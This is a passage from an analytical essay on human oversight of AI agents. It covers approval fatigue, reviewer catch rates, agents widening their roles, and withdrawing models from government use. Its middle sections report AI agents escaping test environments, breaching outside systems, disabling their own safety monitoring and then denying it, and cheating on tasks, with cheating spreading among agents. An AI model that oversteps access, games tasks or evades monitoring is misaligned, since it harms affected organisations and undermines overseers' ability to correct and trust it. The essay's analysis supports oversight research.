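For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

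Three-quarters of those respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they behave this way, a user who approves a request to read a harmless file without much scrutiny may still stop a request to delete a database.

Wu and colleagues found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers can read finished code when it suits them, but a request to run a command interrupts their work, and the command may have effects that never appear in the code.

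Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have made them both more likely to hear of problems and less careful about approvals. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unchecked approvals for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show cause, but it is still evidence against the hope behind the AI Act that awareness of automation bias will protect reviewers from it.

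Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without looking closely. This may be because careful people use such comparisons more, but it is also plausible that people check better when they have something specific to check.

If attention runs out, asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation of a reviewer who tires. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

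r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and from the 65th onwards catches only one dangerous action in five.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might attempt, most of them hard to judge. An automatic check scored each action for risk and sent the riskier ones to the simulated reviewer. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. Sending fewer than that let more dangerous actions through, because the automatic check allowed too many of them by itself. With a reviewer who could handle 50 actions before tiring, the best share to send rose to 72%.

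The finding that more requests can make oversight worse comes from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. The simulation didn't measure fatigue in real reviewers, and the formula leaves out breaks, second reviewers and the extra care people say they take with unusual requests. The simulation is useful mainly because it shows that approving requests uses up attention as well as paid time, so each harmless request leaves less attention for a dangerous one that may come later.

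Fewer requests do not necessarily make reviewers more careful, and a shorter queue helps only if they use the time it frees to review what remains. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40% among those who judged every action. Eighteen requests in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so this result does not refute Turan's model. People who had chosen "ask" may have felt they had already taken their precaution.

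### Reviewing with fewer staff

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and the security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference in Washington that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff.

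Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", with continuous monitoring. He would let them run without a person only on a network that the agency had analysed and protected well. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The approach suits computer security better than some of the department's other work, because a monitor can cut off an agent that connects to a forbidden server but cannot easily detect that an agent has misread a farmer's claim for drought relief.

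Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child, where the adult who handed it over remains responsible for the consequences. But making someone responsible doesn't ensure that errors are caught. An agency can take responsibility for a decision that nobody reviewed, and an employee who must approve 800 decisions a day may be blamed for errors no one could have caught at that speed.

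Staff cuts sharpen the disagreement because they remove both the reviewers and the staff who could do the work instead of AI. An agency that is still legally required to have humans review cases but loses half its reviewers has to slow down, hire, or give each case half the time. The last option adds no expense to the budget, so it is the one to watch for.

### When review is worth its cost

The original refund calculation counted only errors that clerks would catch. Suppose instead that the agent makes 50 serious errors a year in total, each costing $5,000, and the clerks catch half of them. Review then prevents $125,000 of loss for $200,000 in wages. Even a company that bears the whole loss will drop it, and making the company more liable won't change that, because it already pays for everything. Including h, the share of errors that reviewers catch, the company drops review when

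n × c > s × h × E × L

where E is the total number of serious errors and the other terms are as before. A company that bears the whole loss keeps review only if its clerks catch more than 80% of the errors.

A law can require review anyway, and there may be good reasons for it, such as giving customers a person to argue with. But it is much easier to check whether a clerk approved each refund than whether the clerk read it. If the company cuts the time per refund to 30 seconds, the cost of reviewing all 100,000 refunds falls to $25,000. If the clerks then catch only 5% of the errors, review prevents $12,500 of loss. The company has complied with the law, but customers are almost as exposed to errors as they would be without review.

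Adding a second reviewer, as the AI Act requires for some biometric matches, helps less than it seems to. If two clerks each catch half the errors, independently of each other, they catch 75% between them. Together they prevent $187,500 of loss but cost $400,000. If both see the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors.

Choosing what to review helps far more. If the company reviews only the 10,000 largest refunds, and these contain all the errors, clerks who catch half the errors prevent losses worth more than six times what the clerks cost. Errors also become ten times as common in the queue, at one in 200 refunds, so a clerk sees one every day or two instead of every three or four weeks. The company could then afford to have clerks spend four times as long on each refund.

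This depends on knowing where the errors are. Large refunds are easy to pick out, but in Turan's simulation, poor sorting let dangerous actions skip the reviewer. Better automatic screening would help. In Yan's experiment, an AI screener cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10, and participants still blocked 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% among those who judged every request. But Anthropic reports that its automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in an international statement of research priorities that when AI oversees AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

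Reviewers also need knowledge that the system lacks. The bird identifiers improved on the AI because they were good at identifying birds, and a clerk who can phone the customer can learn things that aren't in the agent's summary. Where the AI is better at the task and has the same information, a reviewer will do more good by looking for out-of-scope requests than by redoing the agent's work.

Reviewers must also be able to refuse in practice. A clerk needs the authority to hold a payment, and a quota that counts only completed refunds is harder to meet if the clerk uses that authority. The system must also wait for the reviewer's decision before it acts. The airline's crew schedules need repair within seconds, so no sensible level of staffing would make review work, and limits built into the software are a better choice.

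A deployer can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. The refund company could add 100 false refunds to the queue over a year, block them from being paid, and count how many the clerks refuse. If they refuse 50, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The planted errors would also give the clerks more to find, which should help keep them alert. A regulator could ask for the catch rate instead of a signature on every decision, and a company whose clerks caught 10% would know to spend the money on a lower refund cap instead.

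## Whether AI systems stay in the roles they were given

A cap on the refunds an AI agent can issue protects a company only while the agent is subject to it. A clerk who is tired of approval requests may switch them off, the agent may find another way to pay, or the company may buy an upgrade that also negotiates with suppliers. A system's role can therefore widen because of its users, the system itself, or the firms that sell and run it. A rule that restrains one of these may do little to restrain the others.

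### Users who stop approving each action

The best figures on users come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which drew on millions of interactions. Some were in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The rest came through its public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. There, Anthropic could see individual tool calls, such as running a program or sending a message, but could not link them into sessions.

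Users can switch off Claude Code's permission requests by turning on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40%. On the five-level scale, turning it on moves the user from approver to observer. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

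These figures could mean that oversight weakens as people get used to the agent, since approval fatigue would also increase automatic approval. The API data are consistent with this, because people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users target their oversight better, watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving trivial steps. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

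People's reasons for interrupting suggest that both readings are partly right. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping the agent from doing something it had no permission to do was not among the common reasons. So experienced users seem to be watching, but mainly to see whether the work is going well. They might not interrupt an agent that read a private file on the way to a correct result.

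The averages may also exaggerate how much individuals change. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 probably trusted the tool from the start. But such heavy use is becoming ordinary. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that Claude Code use averaged 20 hours a week.

Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls made through its API came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. It also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The estimate could also have missed some human involvement, because Anthropic could not see reviews that took place later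 in a customer's own system. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and people can test code before they release it, so the figures may be weak evidence about law or medicine.

The 0.8% is also a share of tool calls, not of jobs. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls in a day would take four irreversible actions.

Anthropic concludes that governments should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. That advice is convenient for a company that sells agents, and no outsider can check the underlying data. But the advice does fit the experiments on reviewers, who let a good deal of overreach through even when they judged every request.

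### Systems that overstep

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

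In July, a group of agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) also lists a breach at another company, Modal.

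Other OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May. OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers had documented it, and explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Such delays matter because people outside the company cannot correct an AI system's role if they do not know it has widened.

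In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also by Anthropic, examines tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

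Narrower roles would have helped more in some of these cases than in others, depending on how the systems got their access. In the Anthropic cases, people mostly gave them that access. In the four security tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. In the UK tests, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. A working block on the connection would have kept the models inside the test environments. Narrower permissions would have done less to prevent the Hugging Face breach, because the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them.

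These Anthropic tests all involved hacking tasks, with some of the usual safeguards off, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how an agent that books meetings would behave. Serious cases also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further incidents as severe as the four. But an earlier search had missed one of the four, and Anthropic found the records only while gathering material for METR.

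The largest collection of reports from everyday use is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, with 3,607 reports that users posted publicly. An AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 6.6% as involving unauthorised access. It rated 3.4% as severe and nearly 41% as doing no real damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and without knowing how many tasks went well, we can't turn them into a failure rate.

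METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A later report is less reassuring. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

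### How much cheating depends on the model

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures a milder kind of overstepping across 20 models by testing how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

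| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

On these figures, a company that switched its agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash could have almost eight times as much cheating, even if it kept every permission the same. Deployers should therefore approve a role for a particular model, and test again before switching to another.

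An agent that cheated in 0.8% of tasks, the best score, would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992^100). At 4.1%, the chance would be about 98%. Real tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do. But cheating may be more common than the scores suggest if models behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may do this more often than it believes.

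OpenAI has the lowest scores in the tracker even though it has the longest list of published incidents. Most of those incidents happened months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and the tracker tests single agents, while the Hugging Face and wiki incidents involved groups. A developer that publishes its incidents will also look worse than one that doesn't.

AI agents may be harder to keep within limits when they work in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of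 those that had seen an empty record.

A firm that divides work among many narrow agents, as Drexler proposes, would therefore need to control what each agent can read as well as what it may do. If a checking agent rejects a bad piece of work, the system should probably also remove that work from the shared record.

### Firms that sell wider roles

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked, using whatever accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta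 puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

A user still chooses which accounts to connect, which limits the agent's role. But the firm decides what the agent may do with a connected account without asking the user, and a change to that setting reaches every customer at once. Suppose 10 million people each have an agent that sends one email a day on its own initiative, and one email in 10,000 is a serious mistake. Agents would then send 1,000 such emails a day, and nobody could recall them. A purchase is easier to reverse, if the user notices it and the shop accepts returns.

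These products also reach people who are less able to supervise them than programmers are. Claude Code's users can run the code and see whether it works, but someone whose agent has declined an invitation or picked an insurance policy may not find out for months that it chose badly. Competition explains the speed of these launches, but neither company had to let its agent act without asking first. We can't tell from the launches alone whether customers would have left if the agents had asked them to confirm large purchases.

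### AI that helps build AI

Developers have widened AI's role most inside their own companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents were already doing significant engineering work there. For 11 weeks between August and October, METR studied AI's effect on R&D at Anthropic by reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

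The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought that evidence could speed up competitors.

A faster pace weakens any rule that relies on periodic checks. If Anthropic reviewed its agents' permissions every six months, each review at the doubled pace would have to cover as much change as previously happened in a year. The agents may also work on the software that monitors them or on the training of their successors, and a mistake there could affect every later role.

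Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called it plausible in the private version of the report that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

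A company set a threshold for its own use of AI, and outsiders with private access judged the evidence less favourable than the public statement suggested. This need not imply bad faith, because an estimate just below two is hard to distinguish from an estimate just above two. But a threshold that depends on such an estimate gives the company a lot of discretion.

### Keeping a model inside the company

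Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies should not release stronger models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest models, and some want training to stop altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

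Restricting a model to internal use reduces the number of users and prevents criminals from misusing it as customers, but it doesn't narrow what the model does for the company. A bank's agent can access the bank's records, while an AI developer's agent may be able to access the code that trains and monitors other models. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use.

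Mills reports that companies could offer outsiders products for science or mathematics without giving them general access to the model. For example, a chemist might submit a problem and get back a proposed molecule. This would limit the model's role outside the company, but its role inside would need separate limits.

For now, the main protection may be that models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic had been correct to call the risk from its models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

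That protection is weakening. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also for METR, found that the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models can now reach 27 hours. Another year of this trend would increase the figure about tenfold (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but a finding of low risk from July can't safely justify the same role the following July.

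### What a rule can stop

Rules about AI roles are most effective at constraining users when an organisation controls the software. An employer can disable automatic approval for payments and deletions but leave it on for reading files, so that staff cannot switch off the most important checks. It can do much less about an employee who connects a personal agent to a work inbox. People who use agents at home set their own rules, within the options the seller provides.

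Clear instructions do a surprising amount to keep AI systems from overstepping their roles. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its own ability at chess. The model used a separate chess program in all 20 attempts, but in none of five when Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning. Five attempts are few, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some apparent cheating comes from vague limits. An agent told only to "keep costs down", for example, might cancel a contract, which the instruction "do not cancel any contract" would prevent. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, similarly objects that calling agents "rogue" treats them as human and obscures the real issues.

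Clear wording is not enough to keep every model within its instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security tasks with increasingly strict instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated successfully, and stricter wording led four models to cheat more.

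Limits outside the model do not depend on its compliance. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat and used fixed software rules to check each tool call. The rules cut successful cheats by roughly 79%. This was a security vendor's own test, and some cheats still got through, but models told to cheat are a harder case than models that merely drift. Deployers have good reason to use both methods and to check that the software limits are switched on, since a faulty setup caused all four of Anthropic's security-test incidents.

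A role rule does least to constrain the firm that wrote it. OpenAI can quickly change what Dots may do, and a developer can give its internal agents more access without telling anyone. Only a rule enforced by someone else would bind them, and the enforcer would have to know what the roles are. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover OpenAI's incidents. The voluntary framework OpenAI announced in September is for reporting incidents, so even if the company follows it, outsiders would learn about an agent's wider access only after something had gone wrong.

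## Whether a role can be taken back

Discovering that an AI system's role is too wide does little good unless the deployer can narrow or end that role. A deployer may be able to undo the system's past actions and still depend on the system, like the lender with the loan-approval chatbot.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims. In the first month, the insurer can switch the agent off and have its claims staff do the work. Two years later, half of those staff have left and the rest have settled few claims by hand since the agent arrived. The fraud team's software reads codes that the agent attaches to each claim, so stopping the agent would disrupt the fraud checks too. Employees have written hundreds of instructions to suit one model, and the supplier stores the old records in its own format.

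Low introductory prices can speed this up. US agencies got Claude for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents per agency. Wilkinson reports that as the first offers neared their end, agencies were dealing with their dependence on promotional pricing.

David Collingridge, a researcher on technology policy, described the general problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else relies on it that change is slow and expensive. He doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and advised choosing technologies whose problems people could correct cheaply.

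A gradual rollout eases the dilemma when harm shows up early. If an agent misreads one claim in 50, a three-month trial with the old staff still in place will probably reveal the problem. A trial is much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in a flood year, or a loss of skill among the staff.

### A fall in doctors' unaided detection

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They then did some examinations with the AI and some without, depending on the date.

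The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with unaided examinations in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

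The researchers cautioned that the study was observational, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop. In an accompanying commentary, Omer Ahmad of University College London nevertheless treated it as the first real-world clinical evidence of this kind of deskilling. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London was more doubtful. The total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and he suggested that the heavier workload might have made doctors miss more.

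Another figure in the study supports Osmani's doubt. With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their unaided rate before the AI was introduced. Since such AI usually raises detection, the workload or the patients had probably changed as well. The study is therefore a good reason to measure unaided skill, but weak evidence of how much AI reduces it. It also doesn't show how quickly doctors would recover their skill once the AI was gone. That matters most for taking a role back, because a hospital could cope with two weeks of rusty performance far more easily than with two years of retraining.

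### Robodebt

An organisation can also keep a plainly failing system running even when people could still do the work. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed debts from people who had received welfare benefits, is a well-documented case, though it used a fixed formula rather than modern AI.

Before Robodebt, officers who found a mismatch between someone's tax records and reported earnings would examine the case and could ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that checking and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they could not, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, as if the student had hidden A$13,000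 while on benefits.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging had no proper basis in law. A pilot followed in 2015 and the full scheme in 2016. By early 2017 public complaints were widespread, and in March a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. That was more than four years after the pilot and about two years and eight months after Carney's ruling.

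The Australian government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had to refund the A$751 million or so it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The refunds could not undo all of the harm. Two mothers told a royal commission, which reported in 2023, that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

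Stopping Robodebt's calculation was technically easy, but the government had already counted on more than A$1 billion in savings, and officials failed to act on legal advice against the scheme. The tribunal's early rulings also went unpublished, so people with the same problem could not learn from them. An off-switch would have shortened Robodebt only if someone outside the responsible departments could order its use.

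### The order to stop using Claude

The US government's break with Anthropic over limits on military use tested whether an AI can be withdrawn from its roles when the order comes from the top. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*.

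Some agencies switched away from Claude within days. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers who had used Claude for coding moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and that a spokesman said the change had "proceeded easily". The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude for summarising and drafting. It had still been testing the tool and expected no effect on its work.

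The State Department had built its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, so it could quickly replace Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was older, with training data that ended in May 2024, about a year earlier than Claude's, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Staff who had customised their own versions of StateChat also had to move them to the new model.

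The Pentagon had a harder task because Claude was then the only such model on its classified systems. Installing another model takes minutes, but Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff must then reconnect the surrounding software, pass security reviews and learn the new model's faults. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

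Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes the disruption in the first weeks. Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to search data, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform. One contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed the switch, as did the chief information officer of one federal agency, who expected a settlement.

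The deadline also moved. Six months from the announcement would have been 27 August, but a March memo set the deadline at 2 September and an April memo changed it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. Contractors also had trouble finding where Claude was being used, because one company's software often runs on another's. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, used Claude through a cybersecurity firm that accessed it through Amazon's cloud.

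On 10 September, Emil Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic and had finished with Maven months before (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Claude with "no operational impact" (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had led the break with Anthropic and Sankar sells the platform, so both had reason to describe the change as painless. Their accounts are still credible evidence that most of the work moved in a little over six months, well under the 12 to 18 months the contractor had suggested.

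The Pentagon also let units apply to keep Claude for critical national security work with "no viable alternative" if they submitted a plan to reduce the risks (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Only the department's chief information officer could approve an exemption (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). It is unclear how many units received one. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos, and a presidential memorandum in June permitted waivers for pressing needs (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). But parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

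Outside the Pentagon, the withdrawal was partly temporary. Judge Lin suspended the government-wide ban while the case continued, then ruled against it in August (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Agencies that expected the ban to be overturned had little reason to dismantle their Claude setups. The health department had disabled Claude but kept its users' histories (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*).

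Nearly all of this was a change of supplier. Treasury's engineers still write code with AI, StateChat still drafts and translates, and Maven still runs on language models. Staff stopped using AI in only a few places, such as the data queries they did in Excel instead and the personnel office's trial. Officials disliked the Excel stopgap, and the trial had barely begun. The episode shows that a large organisation can replace a model within months when good rivals are available. It is weak evidence that the same organisation could do the work without AI, and changing suppliers would not help if a flaw affected every leading model.

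### Keeping withdrawal possible

Retaining staff is the most direct protection, and its cost is easy to estimate. Suppose the refund company receives 400 refund requests each working day and a clerk needs eight minutes to process one from scratch. A clerk can do 60 a day, so replacing the agent would take about seven clerks. If the company keeps two and needs 60 working days to hire and train the rest, 280 requests a day go unprocessed and the backlog reaches 16,800. Keeping four would cut the backlog to 9,600, but at $30 an hour the two extra clerks cost $120,000 a year. The company can recover some of that by having the extra clerks review the largest refunds, which also keeps them in practice.

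Manual drills keep skills fresh, though evidence from aviation suggests they need to cover more than routine work. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. By analogy, a claims officer who handles easy claims one afternoon a month may stay quick at them but lose the judgment needed for difficult ones.

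The Polish results are less encouraging about drills. Doctors still did 47% of examinations unaided after the AI arrived, far more practice than any drill would give them, so if the AI caused the fall, practice alone did not prevent it. Drills can also harm the people who depend on the service. In the study, the share of patients found to have adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher in AI-assisted examinations than in unaided ones over the same months. If the AI caused that difference, a hospital that did 100 of every 1,000 examinations unaided would miss adenomas in about three more patients than if it had used AI for all 1,000.

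An expiry date ends an AI system's permission unless someone renews it. American surveillance law suggests that such dates work slowly. In 2001, Congress set several new powers to expire at the end of 2005, then repeatedly renewed them. But the 2015 deadline helped reformers end the bulk collection of phone records, and the remaining powers lapsed in 2020 when Congress could not agree. A date gives critics an occasion to press their case, which Robodebt's critics lacked. An expiry date does much less if the organisation can no longer manage without the system, because renewal is then the only practical choice.

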